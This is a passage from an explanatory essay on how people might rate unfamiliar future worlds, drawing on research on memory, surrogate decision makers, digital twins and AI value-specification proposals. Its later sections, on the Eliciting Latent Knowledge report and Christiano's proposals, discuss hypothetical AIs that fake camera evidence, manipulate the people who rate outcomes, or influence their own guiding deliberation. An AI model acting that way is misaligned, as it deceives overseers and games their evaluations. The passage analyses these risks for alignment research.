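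Other studies compare people's memories with what they reported at the time. In *Breast cancer survivors' recollection of their quality of life*, women remembered their earlier quality of life as worse than they had reported on seven of ten scales. Their average score for managing work and daily activities was 72 out of 100 at the time and 41 in memory. By contrast, *Agreement between retrospectively and contemporaneously collected patient-reported outcome measures* found that hip and knee patients remembered their health before surgery as only slightly worse than they had reported. Sore joints may be easier to recall than a whole way of life, which would make ratings of a world from memory less reliable.

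People also tend to judge a past experience by its most intense moment and its end, and neglect how long it lasted. The randomised trial *Memories of colonoscopy* (2003) found that memory failures known from laboratory experiments also occur in awake patients in clinics. A rater who spent fifty quiet years in World B and left during a festival might remember mostly the festival.

Researchers could reduce these errors by recording ratings during the visit, as the dialysis study did with handheld computers. But this would defeat the purpose in World C, where the rating has to come from memory.

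Raters who visit only one world may also give it a noncommittal rating, which *It must be awful for them* (2006) describes as the usual result when people judge one item without context. They could visit several worlds instead, but the order of the visits and comparisons between the worlds would then affect their ratings.

### When the visit changes what the rater wants

L. A. Paul's argument that some experiences change a person's core preferences applies fully to a resident. In one of her examples, a person has the chance to become a vampire. Their friends who are already vampires all love it, but becoming a vampire changes what someone values, so their enthusiasm may be a result of that change. If the person decides by their present preferences, they ignore the vampire who will have to live with the choice, but if they decide by the vampire's preferences, they let tastes they don't have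 determine their future. Paul argues that people can't resolve this by imagining how each outcome would feel and picking the best, which is how they usually make big decisions.

Suppose a rater scores the present at 70 and World B at 40 before visiting World B, then scores the present at 50 and World B at 85 afterwards. The scores may have changed partly because the rater learned what the unfamiliar feeling is like and partly because the rater's tastes changed. The scores alone don't show how much each contributed, and only the learning makes the later scores more accurate by the rater's original standards.

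The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person should give weight to both their present and their future selves. If the earlier scores get a weight of α and the later ones 1 − α, World B comes out ahead when

40α + 85(1 − α) > 70α + 50(1 − α),

which holds if α is below about 0.54. Equal weights would therefore favour World B, but only narrowly, and nothing in the scores fixes the right value of α. The sum also assumes that ten points mean the same to the rater before and after the visit. This is the problem of comparing utilities between people again, now within one person.

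Paul answers that someone can choose a new experience to discover what it is like and who they will become. This may help someone decide about their own life, but it doesn't produce a score for a world. A curious person might want to discover what World B is like and then rate it badly.

Another reply is to look at how the preferences changed. Helgesson and colleagues' review lists ways that patients adapt. Some develop new skills or take up new activities, such as a former cyclist with paraplegia who starts exercising in a wheelchair. Others deny their condition or lower their expectations. Most people would trust a new preference more if it came from skill than from denial. Investigators should therefore examine what happened to the rater during a visit, and discount later scores if the simulation changed the rater's tastes directly. This won't settle every case, because taking on a digital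 person's mind already changes the rater's tastes directly.

### A life that feels good and people still refuse

The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experience they wanted, such as writing a great poem or being loved. They would enter it for life and forget having entered. *The Experience Machine*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that 84 per cent of people said they would refuse in a survey by Dan Weijers, and 71 per cent in one by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven that used a different version of the story. Many philosophers have concluded that people care about more than how life feels from the inside.

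Felipe De Brigard reversed the story by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along and could now leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54 per cent chose reality when told nothing about their real life. The figure was 13 per cent among those told they were really in a maximum security prison, and 50 per cent among those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. De Brigard attributes this to status quo bias, which on this account favours a simulated life as readily as a real one. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) returns to this argument and adds that dislike of risk may also play a part.

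Weijers (2018) reports in *Experience Machine Experiments* that each version had only 24 students, so the difference between 54 and 50 per cent is one person. The students might also have been reluctant to lose the people they knew inside the machine. To test how much relationships matter, Weijers asked 140 Americans whether entering a machine for good would be best for them, and 42 per cent said yes. In another group of 101, who read that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, 68 per cent said yes. Much of people's apparent attachment to reality may therefore be attachment to particular people.

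About a third of those who refused in Weijers's earlier survey also did so for reasons that the story excludes, such as the risk that the machine might break down. To avoid this, Roger Crisp and Eden Lin compare two lives that feel exactly the same, only one of which is in touch with reality. In a survey by Richard Rowland, more than 90 per cent of people said that a stranger should choose the real one, but they could not answer that the two lives were equally good.

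The evidence reveals two problems with simulated visits, though it doesn't show how much people value reality. First, a rater can't learn from a visit whether the poem was really great or the friends were really there, because the visit would feel the same either way. Raters who care about such facts, as some commenters on Ruthenis's post do, also need a trustworthy description. Second, whether a rater would stay is a poor measure of how good the world is, because after a long visit the simulated world has become the life they are used to. Raters should at least answer the question both at home and during the visit.

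### How many visits a world needs

One visit shows one life, and a rater has to judge the whole world. Suppose investigators pick viewpoints at random from all the inhabitants, and a share f of those inhabitants suffer some serious harm. The chance that n visits include at least one of them is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

The table applies this to World B's 10¹⁵ people and assumes that a visitor who lives as a harmed person always notices the harm.

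| Share harmed | People harmed in World B | Chance of meeting the harm in 1,000 visits | Visits needed for a 95 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 trillion | over 99.9 per cent | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 trillion | 63 per cent | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 billion | 0.1 per cent | about 3 million |

A thousand visits to World B are enough to find a common harm, but they would almost certainly miss one that affects a billion people. If all 1,000 visits went well, investigators could be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of people were harmed, and that could still be nearly three trillion people.

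Short visits are even less likely to reveal a rare harm. If a harm affects one person in 1,000 and lasts for one year of an eighty-year life, a visit to a random day of a random life has a 1 in 80,000 chance of revealing it. The chance that at least one of 1,000 such visits reveals it is about 1.2 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if each visit covers a whole life. But each whole-life visit would take a lifetime unless the simulation ran faster than ordinary life.

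"At random" can also mean either picking people at random or picking moments of life at random. Imagine a world in which half the people live happily for a hundred years and the other half live for one hour in agony. Half the visits will be to someone in agony if investigators pick people, but fewer than one in 800,000 will be if they pick moments. Digital people might have lives of very different lengths, so this choice could determine whether World B seems very good or very bad.

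How much a missed harm matters depends on the rater's ethics. If most lives in World B are worth 90 and one in a million is worth −10,000, the average falls by only about 0.01. A rater who cares about average or total welfare can ignore this. But 1,000 good visits should give little reassurance to a rater who believes that no amount of happiness can make up for a billion people in agony.

Investigators could send extra visitors to places where they expect trouble, such as prisons and hospitals, but this helps only if they can tell where the people who suffer are likely to be. If one person in a million in World B were like the people of World C, in agony but reporting contentment, investigators would have no record of where to look and would again need about three million random visits. They should also draw the viewpoints only after the optimiser has settled on a world, so that it can't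 make just those lives pleasant.

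## Asking someone else to predict the rating

Nobody could visit a world three million times, so raters would have to rely on other people's visits or do without visits. A proxy is a person or model whose judgement of a world is used in place of the rater's own. The simplest kind is only meant to predict what the rater would say or feel, not to judge more wisely than the rater. How much to trust a proxy depends on what information it has about the world, how closely it resembles the rater, and whether anyone can check its predictions.

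### People who have been there

The 17th-century writer François de La Rochefoucauld advised anyone who badly wants something to look first at how happy its owners are. Psychologists call this surrogation. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert et al., 2009) tested surrogation in two experiments with students.

In the first experiment, women went on five-minute speed dates. Before the date, some saw the man's photograph and a short profile, which gave his age, height, home town and favourite film, book and song. Others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him, on a scale from 1 to 100. Each woman predicted how much she would enjoy the date, then scored her enjoyment afterwards. Predictions based on the other woman's score had 49 per cent less error than those based on the profile, according to Time's *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what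 you will like* (2009). Yet 84 per cent of the women thought a profile would help them more with their next date. The experiment was small, with 33 women according to Time and 25 according to the published abstract, presumably because the other eight only supplied scores.

In the second experiment, 88 students each wrote a story that a peer would use to assign them a personality type. They predicted how they would feel if they got the least flattering of three types. Some based their predictions on descriptions of the types, and others only on how one fellow student had felt after getting that result. Predictions based on the fellow student's report had 63 per cent less error than those based on the descriptions.

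A report of this kind helps because the reader doesn't have to imagine the event, which people often do badly. But the reader may also differ from the person reporting. Bownds (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, a blog post that reprints part of the paper, includes the condition that follows: surrogation beats imagination when people differ little and imagine badly, and loses when the opposite is true. A simple model makes this exact. Let σ² be the variance in how much different people enjoy the same event, and let s² be the average squared error of people's own forecasts. Someone who instead uses the average report of n randomly chosen people will have an average squared error of

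σ² · (1 + 1/n).

One honest report therefore predicts the rating better than imagination does if s² is more than 2σ². More reports reduce the error, but not below σ², because the rater may not be typical.

Gilbert expects people to differ little, because their feelings come largely from bodily mechanisms that evolved long ago. People everywhere prefer warmth to cold and friends to enemies. This supports relying on the inhabitants' reports in World A. World B's digital people need not share any of these mechanisms, so they can't serve as a random sample of people like the rater. Their contentment may be real but still be weak evidence of how a human would feel there. In World C, the inhabitants' reports are useless as evidence.

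Human visitors would make better surrogates for World B, and one visitor could report to thousands of raters. Visitors should report soon after their visit, because people remember past happiness badly, as Gilbert warns in Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010). Even a prompt report only predicts how a visit would feel, and many raters care about more than that.

### Relatives deciding for patients

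When a patient can no longer make decisions, doctors in most US states turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative, who must choose what the patient would have chosen. The surrogate knows the patient well but may know little about the illness.

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a review by David Shalowitz and colleagues, combined 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Patients said which treatments they would want in hypothetical scenarios, such as a coma after a stroke, and surrogates separately guessed their answers. The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand. A few studies differ on the effect of discussion. One from 1994, listed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, linked it to a 29 per cent increase in accuracy among 50 pairs.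 But *I Wish I Knew* suggests that discussion mainly reduces how many surrogates say they don't know, which would mean it makes them more confident but not more accurate.

Surrogates can also score well while knowing almost nothing about the individual. A study of 200 pairs and four stroke scenarios, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, found 96 per cent agreement on whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug rather than no treatment. But 97.5 per cent of patients wanted the drug, so a surrogate who always answered "yes" would have done slightly better. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

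κ = (p − c) ÷ (1 − c),

where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected if surrogates' answers had no connection to their own patient's. Here p is 0.96 and c is about 0.951, so κ is only 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one scenario about joining a clinical trial, κ was −0.02.

Most of the surrogates' errors were on the side of caution. In a second trial scenario, 34 surrogates wrongly predicted that the patient would refuse to take part, and 18 wrongly predicted agreement. For a procedure to remove the clot, the figures were 17 and 9. If relatives make the same mistake about strange worlds, they will predict lower ratings for World B than the raters would give.

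A crude statistical rule can predict patients' treatment choices as accurately as surrogates do. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) tested a rule that ignores who the patient is and predicts that they would want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. The rule was right in 78.5 per cent of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4 per cent of the same cases. Shalowitz and colleagues think the surrogates did better than their usual 68 per cent because these scenarios were easier and involved things the public knows about, such as comas and resuscitation. Accuracy on familiar scenarios may therefore overstate accuracy on strange ones, even within medicine.

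Later predictors use more information. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed one in 2014, based on surveys that link treatment wishes to traits such as age, education and religion. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes a working version built with data from 1,811 Swiss participants. It predicted with up to 70.6 per cent accuracy whether people would want resuscitation, and did so more accurately than their partners did. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, want to train a language model on data about the individual patient, but they have not yet finished a prototype.

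### Language models that imitate one person

Researchers already build such models, called digital twins, for surveys. They give a language model a person's past answers, interviews or posts and tell it to answer new questions as that person would. A twin need not have any experiences, unlike the digital people in World B.

A set of twins can reproduce a population's overall ratings while getting every individual's rating wrong. Suppose half of a group would rate World B at 20 and the other half at 80, but the twins predict 80 for the first half and 20 for the second. The average and spread would be exactly right, but every individual prediction would be off by 60 points. Ruthenis's criterion could still work despite this error, because it only counts how many people rank a world highly. Twins that all answered 50 would also get the average right, but they would be a bigger problem for the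 criterion because they would hide the disagreement.

Existing digital twins do understate how much people disagree. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. Their average answer also differed reliably from the human average on 105 outcomes.

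Peng and colleagues measured individual accuracy as 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, as a fraction of the answer scale. The twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers and 0.746 for a model that knew only 14 demographic facts about each person. The twins were somewhat better at telling people apart, though the correlation between twins' and people's answers was only about 0.20. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those the same model gave with no personal information than to those of the person it was imitating.

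Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had more success in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and have since rerun their tests with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Simulations given both interviews and survey answers matched 72.8 per cent of people's answers to questions about politics, religion, family and similar topics. When asked again two weeks later, people matched their own earlier answers 79.5 per cent of the time. The simulations agreed with the people they were based on more often than with a generic simulation, whereas Peng and colleagues found the reverse. The newer model may explain part of the difference. The questions may too, because Park and colleagues used a long-established survey and Peng and colleagues designed many of theirs.

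Researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency, a method that *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains. By that measure, Park and colleagues' simulations score 92 per cent. But always choosing the most common answer would score 75 per cent, so the simulations close about two-thirds of the gap between that guess and people's own consistency. In games played for real money, the interviews and surveys didn't help. The simulations' average error was 0.29 of the scale, compared with 0.28 for always predicting the average choice.

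Twins also tend to do worse for unusual people and on unusual questions. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, had GPT-4 and other older models fill in personality questionnaires after reading a person's social media posts. The models did better for people with middling traits and often placed people at the extremes near the middle. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, had models predict Taiwanese voters' answers to 14 questions from their answers to 28 others. On whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification, an issue with no close Western equivalent, the models averaged 23 per cent. A conventional statistical model trained on other voters' answers reached 56 per cent. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training makes language models hedge on this topic.

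The table compares predictions by proxies who know something about the individual with predictions that use no personal information. The studies measure accuracy differently, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Test | Proxy with personal knowledge | Prediction without it |
|---|---|---|
| Life-saving treatment, Shalowitz and colleagues | 78.4% (surrogates) | 78.5% (one rule for everyone) |
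| Clot-dissolving drug, stroke study | 96% (surrogates) | 97.5% (always "yes") |
| New studies, Peng and colleagues | 74.8% (twins) | 73.4% (same model, told nothing) |
| Taiwanese survey, Ku and colleagues | 52.1% (best language model) | 46.6% (most common answer) |
| American survey, Park and colleagues | 72.8% (simulations) | 59.3% (most common answer) |

Most of each proxy's accuracy could come from knowing how people in general answer, but nobody knows how people would rate World B if they understood it.

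### Why nobody can check a proxy on World B

Investigators can easily check whether a twin predicts what someone will say after reading a description of World B, by showing that person the description. The person's answer will still have all the faults of ratings from descriptions. A proxy would be most valuable if it could predict the person's informed rating of World B, but investigators have no such rating to compare its prediction with.

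Medicine has a milder version of this problem. Earp and colleagues note that nobody can ask an incapacitated patient whether a prediction was right. The patient may die, and one who recovers may no longer want what they wanted before. Researchers therefore test surrogates on people who can still answer, using hypothetical scenarios. The 68 per cent figure thus measures how well surrogates predict reactions to a description. Patients may want something else once they are ill. A review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* found that about 30 per cent change their preferences unpredictably.

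*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) examines the usual method for filling in missing human answers, in which researchers show that a model matches people where human data exist and then use it where none do. Some researchers have proposed using this method to study past or future attitudes. The paper argues that the method can't rule out systematic errors. In one study it cites, language models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects from 156 experiments, but they also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant in people.

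Peng and colleagues found that a proxy can pass a familiar test and fail a new one. People tend to keep a preselected option, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment, probably because the underlying model's training data described that experiment, but they failed to reproduce the effect in a newly designed one. A researcher who had run only the classic experiment would have concluded that twins respond to defaults as people do.

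Statistical calibration can correct a proxy's errors if some human answers are available. In its simplest form, the corrected average is

(average prediction over all cases) + (average of human answer minus prediction, over the cases where both exist).

If twins rate a set of worlds at 70 on average, and people rate a random sample of those worlds 10 points lower than their twins do, the corrected average is 60. The sample has to come from the same set of worlds, because a correction based on worlds like World A might not improve the prediction for World B, or might make it worse.

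### A perfect record and a wrong answer

A proxy could be right about every familiar world and badly wrong about World B. Suppose a rater's informed rating of a world is

R = c − k · d,

where c is how content its people are, from 0 to 100, and d is how far their minds differ from human minds, from 0 for no difference to 1 for World B. The rater would take off k points for a difference as large as World B's. In every familiar world d is 0, so k has no effect on the rating, and no number of familiar cases can reveal what it is.

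Suppose one proxy assumes k is 0 and another assumes it is 60. Both correctly predict the rating of every familiar world. If c is 90 in World B, the first predicts a rating of 90 and the second predicts 30. If the rater's real k is 0, the second prediction is 60 points too low.

The second proxy's behaviour may give no sign of the error. The proxy may express high confidence, since a model can learn how confident to be only from cases where someone knows the answer. Asking it again won't help much, because a proxy can repeat the same mistake every time, and Park and colleagues' simulations were more consistent with themselves than people were.

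A relative might base the assumed k on their own unease about digital minds, for example, and a language model might derive it from science fiction. Peng and colleagues' twins tended to rate technology as safer and more under human control than their human counterparts did, so similar twins might rate World B too highly.

Investigators can still test proxies before relying on them for World B. They can ask a series of increasingly strange questions to which people know the answers, such as how they felt after moving to a very different country. If a proxy's accuracy falls steadily as the questions get stranger, nobody should trust it on the strangest ones. Steady accuracy is encouraging, but World B is much stranger than any of the test questions, and the proxy may fail on a feature that none of them included.

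### When proxies disagree

If two proxies predict 90 and 30, at least one of them must be wrong by 30 points or more, because no rating is less than 30 points from both. More generally, at least one proxy must be wrong by at least half the gap between the predictions. Investigators can work this out without knowing the true rating, so disagreement is one of the few warnings available for unfamiliar worlds. It doesn't show which proxy is wrong, and there is no reason to think the midpoint of 60 is more likely to be right than either prediction.

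Disagreement between proxies can also help investigators find a question they forgot to ask. In the example, the proxies differ only about k, so the investigators could ask the rater how much it matters that World B's minds are unlike human ones. If the rater doesn't know, the investigators learn that neither prediction is based on anything the rater has said.

Agreement is reassuring only if the proxies would have made different mistakes. A thousand twins of different people may be little better than one if they all run on the same language model, since Peng and colleagues' twins stayed close to their underlying model. Using several models helps less than it might seem to, as Ku and colleagues found that models from three developers mostly had trouble with the same topics. A relative, a twin and a returned visitor draw on more varied evidence. But if none of them has visited World B, all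 three will depend on the same description, and investigators won't be able to detect a shared error by comparing their predictions.

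## Handing the rating to a chain of wiser delegates

A proxy that imitates a rater shares the rater's ignorance of World B. Some philosophers and AI researchers therefore propose that today's people choose a wiser delegate to rate a strange world for them. The delegate could pass the job to someone wiser still.

### The ideal adviser

The most obvious delegate is a better-informed version of the rater. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines turning a person, A, into A+ by giving him unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances. On his account, what is good for A is whatever A+ would want A to want.

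The account relies on what A+ wants for A, rather than for itself, because A+ may have tastes that don't suit A. A+ might long to work on a mathematical problem that A could never follow, and we would learn nothing from this about a good life for A. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) describes Railton's wording as an attempt to avoid this kind of mistake, which philosophers call the conditional fallacy.

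Such an adviser seems ideal for rating World B. Norlin (1995), reviewing a paper by the philosopher Connie Rosati, explains that on accounts like Railton's the adviser understands a person's possible lives in imagination as well as in theory. The adviser would therefore know the feeling that no human has had and have the concept that today's raters lack.

But Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. One problem is the order effect that worried Ruthenis. An adviser who lived first in World B and then in a monastery might rank the two differently from one who lived in them in the reverse order. One reply is to assemble many informed versions of the person, developed from different ages and along different paths, and let them vote and trade, though someone would still have to choose the voting rules.

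Rosati doubts that people have any reason to obey a self who has changed so much. Becoming fully informed might change what a person cares about, so that the advice comes from something like a stranger. According to the thesis *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, she also argues that the account identifies people with their current motives and so neglects their ideals about what kind of person to be. The thesis replies that these ideals are among a person's motives, so the account can include them. This reply doesn't settle the worry about change, which Paul's vampire example also raises.

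Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, finds a limit that applies even if the adviser's values stay the same. An adviser can't sensibly want people to have a desire that would be irrational for them, or one they have no rational way to acquire. The advice is therefore limited by what the adviser could reliably convey. If nobody can convey World B's feeling to people who haven't had it, the adviser may know that World B is wonderful but be unable to recommend that an ordinary person want it. The person could accept the recommendation on trust, but then it matters whether the adviser deserves that trust.

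Philosophers still dispute the account. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) challenges Railton's analysis, which treats what is good for a person as a natural fact that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

### Christiano's 2012 proposal

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) turned a similar idea into a goal for an AI. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a goal by describing how to work it out.

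The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* summarises the proposal. It starts with a mathematical model of one human brain and an environment in which the modelled brain spends centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI's utility function is whatever the brain settles on:

U = D(b, e, t),

where D is the result of the deliberation, b is the brain, e is the environment and t is the time allowed. Nobody has to run the process. The definition fixes an answer in the same way that "the number of primes less than a googolplex" fixes a number that nobody has counted, and the AI would act on its best estimate.

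According to the blog post, b, e and t are value judgements presented as technical choices. Hunger makes the blogger less charitable and less able to think clearly, which is a reason to leave it out of the model. But knowing what hunger is like may also be a basis of empathy, which is a reason to keep it in. Someone must also decide whose brain to copy, at what age, and when to stop. Few people have firm moral views that would settle whether a simulation should run for 300 years or 3,000.

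Readers of the proposal also asked whether an AI could influence the deliberation meant to guide it. A deliberator who tried to predict the AI's behaviour might end up defining a goal that is easy for the AI to achieve. One reply was that the deliberator should take no input from the AI and shouldn't simulate it until they know how to do so safely.

Christiano thought the proposal was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. The proposal later inspired Stuart Armstrong's idea of siren worlds, which pass inspection while hiding something terrible.

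In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano suggests having the deliberator rate the AI's possible actions instead of whole worlds:

U′(a) = how good I would judge action a to be, after an idealised process of reflection.

He argues that actions are "close to home", whereas people who had to judge a vast and complex world might need to think for so long that they became very different people. The deliberator must still understand what each action would lead to, so judging a plan to build World B would require some view of World B. But the deliberator only has to be as wise as the AI, because consequences that the AI can't anticipate won't affect what it does.

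### The 2021 procedure, step by step

A later proposal replaces the single long deliberation with many short steps, taken by people living ordinary lives. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes it in an appendix.

The report is mainly about how to make an AI reveal what it knows. In its running example, an AI guards a diamond by choosing plans based on what it predicts a camera will show. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, could look perfect on screen. The AI must in some sense know about the swap or tampering to predict the picture, and the aim is to train it to report this when asked.

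If this worked, people could ask the AI, which the report calls M, whether they would really be alive and well tomorrow under a given plan or would only look that way on camera. The delegation procedure uses these answers:

1. M considers many possible worlds, each resulting from different actions. Most of them contain people to whom the rater could delegate, such as the rater's own future selves.
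2. The rater compares these people by what happens to them over the next 24 hours. For example, H₁ might be the rater tomorrow if the AI locks the door, and H₁′ the rater tomorrow if it doesn't. If M reports that H₁′ missed a meal and nothing else differs, the rater picks H₁.
3. M predicts whom H₁ would pick in the same way. This is H₂. Nobody can ask H₁ directly, because H₁ is still in the future.
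4. H₂ picks H₃, who picks H₄, and so on for a long time.
5. M predicts how much the last delegate would like each action that the AI could take today, and the AI picks an action on that basis.

The default delegate is a near-future self, because people tend to trust versions of themselves that are much like them now. A rater who is about to die, or who thinks someone else would decide more wisely, can pick another person or a machine. Two powerful AI systems could help by debating which candidate is better, using M's answers to settle factual disputes. Each person judges only a small change, but the chain can end with someone who understands things that the first rater couldn't.

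Christiano and colleagues offer this as a sketch and don't claim that it is precise or necessarily desirable. Because the future is uncertain, each delegate would choose a probability distribution over successors, and someone would have to decide how to combine the successors' judgements. A distribution may also be safer than a single successor, since a candidate who stands out among a huge number may be unusually likely to choose badly.

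### What the procedure assumes

The procedure depends on several assumptions:

- The AI honestly answers questions about the futures it predicts.
- It is relatively easy to keep people safe and fairly happy, even while the AI carries out complex plans to gain influence and keep options open.
- People accept a future in which AI systems mostly provide the basics and wait for future people to work out what is good.
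- The AI is as smart as any unaligned AI it competes with, and can do basic reasoning about what people want and what future people will say.
- The people in the chain are broadly reasonable and can do the same basic reasoning.

The first assumption is the problem that the rest of the report tries to solve. Researchers can train an AI only on questions that people can answer. On those questions, an AI that reports the truth gives the same answers as one that reports what a person would conclude from the video, just as two proxies with different values of k agree on every familiar world. The two AIs give different answers only where people can't check.

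Even an honest AI would only have to answer questions that already have a clear meaning for the person asking. Christiano and colleagues call this "narrow" elicitation. It covers "Am I still alive?" but not whether an alien form of life matters morally, because answering that may require concepts that nobody has yet. Christiano and colleagues hope that narrow answers are enough to keep people safe while they develop those concepts.

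The AI only has to protect people, gain influence on their behalf and use it once they have decided what they want, so it doesn't need to know in detail what distant delegates will want. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* gives what it calls a caricature of Christiano's assumptions behind this strategy. These include that almost all powerful actors start with good values, and that they can easily choose a good final goal, such as a social arrangement that would reflect and reach good moral conclusions. Any reason to doubt that such an arrangement is easy to specify is also a reason to doubt the chain.

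Small errors could also add up. Suppose that people delegate once a day and that each handover has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going irreparably wrong. A century contains about 36,500 handovers, so the chance that all of them go well is

0.9999³⁶⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.026,

or less than 3 per cent. If the risk is one in a million per handover, the chance is about 96 per cent. Christiano and colleagues reply that people face this risk anyway, because their daily choices already shape who they will be tomorrow. This is a good answer to someone who thinks the procedure makes things worse, but it gives no reason to think the last delegate's rating will be accurate.

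### Keeping the evaluator out of the world

An AI might find it easier to make future people easy to please than to give them what they want. For example, it might have to make money in a competitive economy to serve them well, but only have to manipulate them to make them say they are satisfied.

The report guards against manipulation by separating the person who rates a world from the people who live in it. Suppose a plan leaves everyone poor but manipulates them into rating their world at 95. Someone in a different possible future, whom the plan hasn't affected, questions the AI about that world and rates it at 20. Only the outsider's rating counts, so the AI gains nothing by manipulating the inhabitants.

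Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the outsider may have different preferences from everyone in the world being rated. This would be a serious problem in rating World B, whose inhabitants all have emotions unlike a human's. The outsider would be like healthy people who rate an illness they have never had, and might make the same mistakes.

### Treating rare conclusions as suspect

This separation doesn't help if someone manipulates the evaluator. In the report's example, a person watches a ten-second advertisement by a brilliant marketer who wants to maximise the number of paperclips. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are great and spends their time making them. The viewer can look back over those years and notice nothing wrong. Narrow elicitation wouldn't reveal the manipulation either, because it allows the AI to describe an event as chance when people don't understand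 its cause.

Christiano and colleagues rely instead on such manipulation being rare unless someone plans it. The viewer could have seen many other advertisements, and had no strong preference between them beforehand. In almost all of those alternative histories, the viewer ends up thinking that a world full of paperclips is bad. The report leaves the idea informal, but one way to write it is

V(w) = Σ p(h) · v_h(w),

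where the sum runs over the histories h that looked equally acceptable beforehand, p(h) is the weight of each, and v_h(w) is the rating that the person would give world w after history h. If 999 equally weighted advertisements lead the viewer to rate the paperclip world at 5 and one leads them to rate it at 100, the average is about 5.1.

The weights can't be the real chances of seeing each advertisement, because the marketer has made sure the viewer sees the effective one. Instead, the AI has to work out what would have happened if the marketer had acted differently. Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could get such answers from an AI, and think this could remain an open problem even if the AI answers narrow questions honestly.

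The average also counts against rare insights. In a society that accepts slavery, a person would accept it too in most of the lives they might have led. If only one book in a thousand would change their mind, the formula discounts that book's influence just as it discounts that of the marketer's advertisement.

### People who slowly go wrong

Christiano and colleagues give their own example in which the average misleads people. Suppose people can live in many different atmospheres without any obvious problem, but in most of them they very slowly go mad. By the time the effects show, they are too subtle and too far from present experience for an observer to recognise. If the AI considers 1,000 such atmospheres and people stay sane in only ten, the sane conclusions are rare, so the procedure would discard them as though someone had planted them.

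The proposed solution is to start from the average but let a good argument override it. If one atmosphere is most like the air people have always breathed, conclusions reached there deserve more trust. The AI needn't understand why the other atmospheres are harmful. It could keep people in familiar conditions, isolate them from some changes, or agree with other AI systems to change things slowly. Favouring whatever would happen by default is not a safe substitute, because the default may include skilled manipulators.

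Christiano and colleagues regard this as a general challenge of rapid technological change, and think it is easier than manipulation because it involves no intelligent opponent. Staying close to familiar conditions seems sensible for air, but it gives little guidance to people deciding whether to create digital minds, for which there are no familiar conditions.

### Improbable futures and distant opinions

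In an online discussion of the report, a reader asked Christiano what advantages the new procedure had over the 2012 proposal. He replied that an AI might not be able to reason about the 2012 definition, and that the hypothetical deliberators in it were so unlike real people that they might reach bad conclusions. The new procedure uses fairly easy predictions about people, along with predictions about the future that any AI seeking power would need to make.

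The reader wasn't convinced that these predictions would be enough. Delegates choose their favourite successors from all the worlds under consideration, so the chain may lead to someone in a very improbable world. An AI can gain power by predicting only probable futures, and might be poor at predicting people in strange ones. Christiano answered that he imagined delegates very similar to the people who will actually exist. "Very alien humans" scared him, partly because they would be hard for the AI to reason about and partly because they might behave strangely.

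The reader also asked how anyone would get the last delegate's opinion about today's decision, since that person would be busy with their own life. Someone could put a copy of the delegate in a virtual environment and explain the situation, but the copy would then know it wasn't in the real world. Christiano had wanted nobody in the chain to think of themselves as hypothetical.

He answered that people should ideally say only what they want their own future to look like. If the AI couldn't provide that future because of a bad decision made long before, that would be a reason not to make the decision today. He doubted that the strong form of this idea could work. People might become wiser and realise that something in their past was bad, but not report it, because the AI would then choose a different past and they would never exist. More generally, people might look for signs that a possible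 future is their own and prefer it for that reason. The AI would then have less incentive to acquire resources for them.

The proposal has an internal conflict. People who judge only their own futures have a motive to approve of them, but to judge other futures they would have to understand worlds very different from their own.

### Carlsmith's doubts about idealised values

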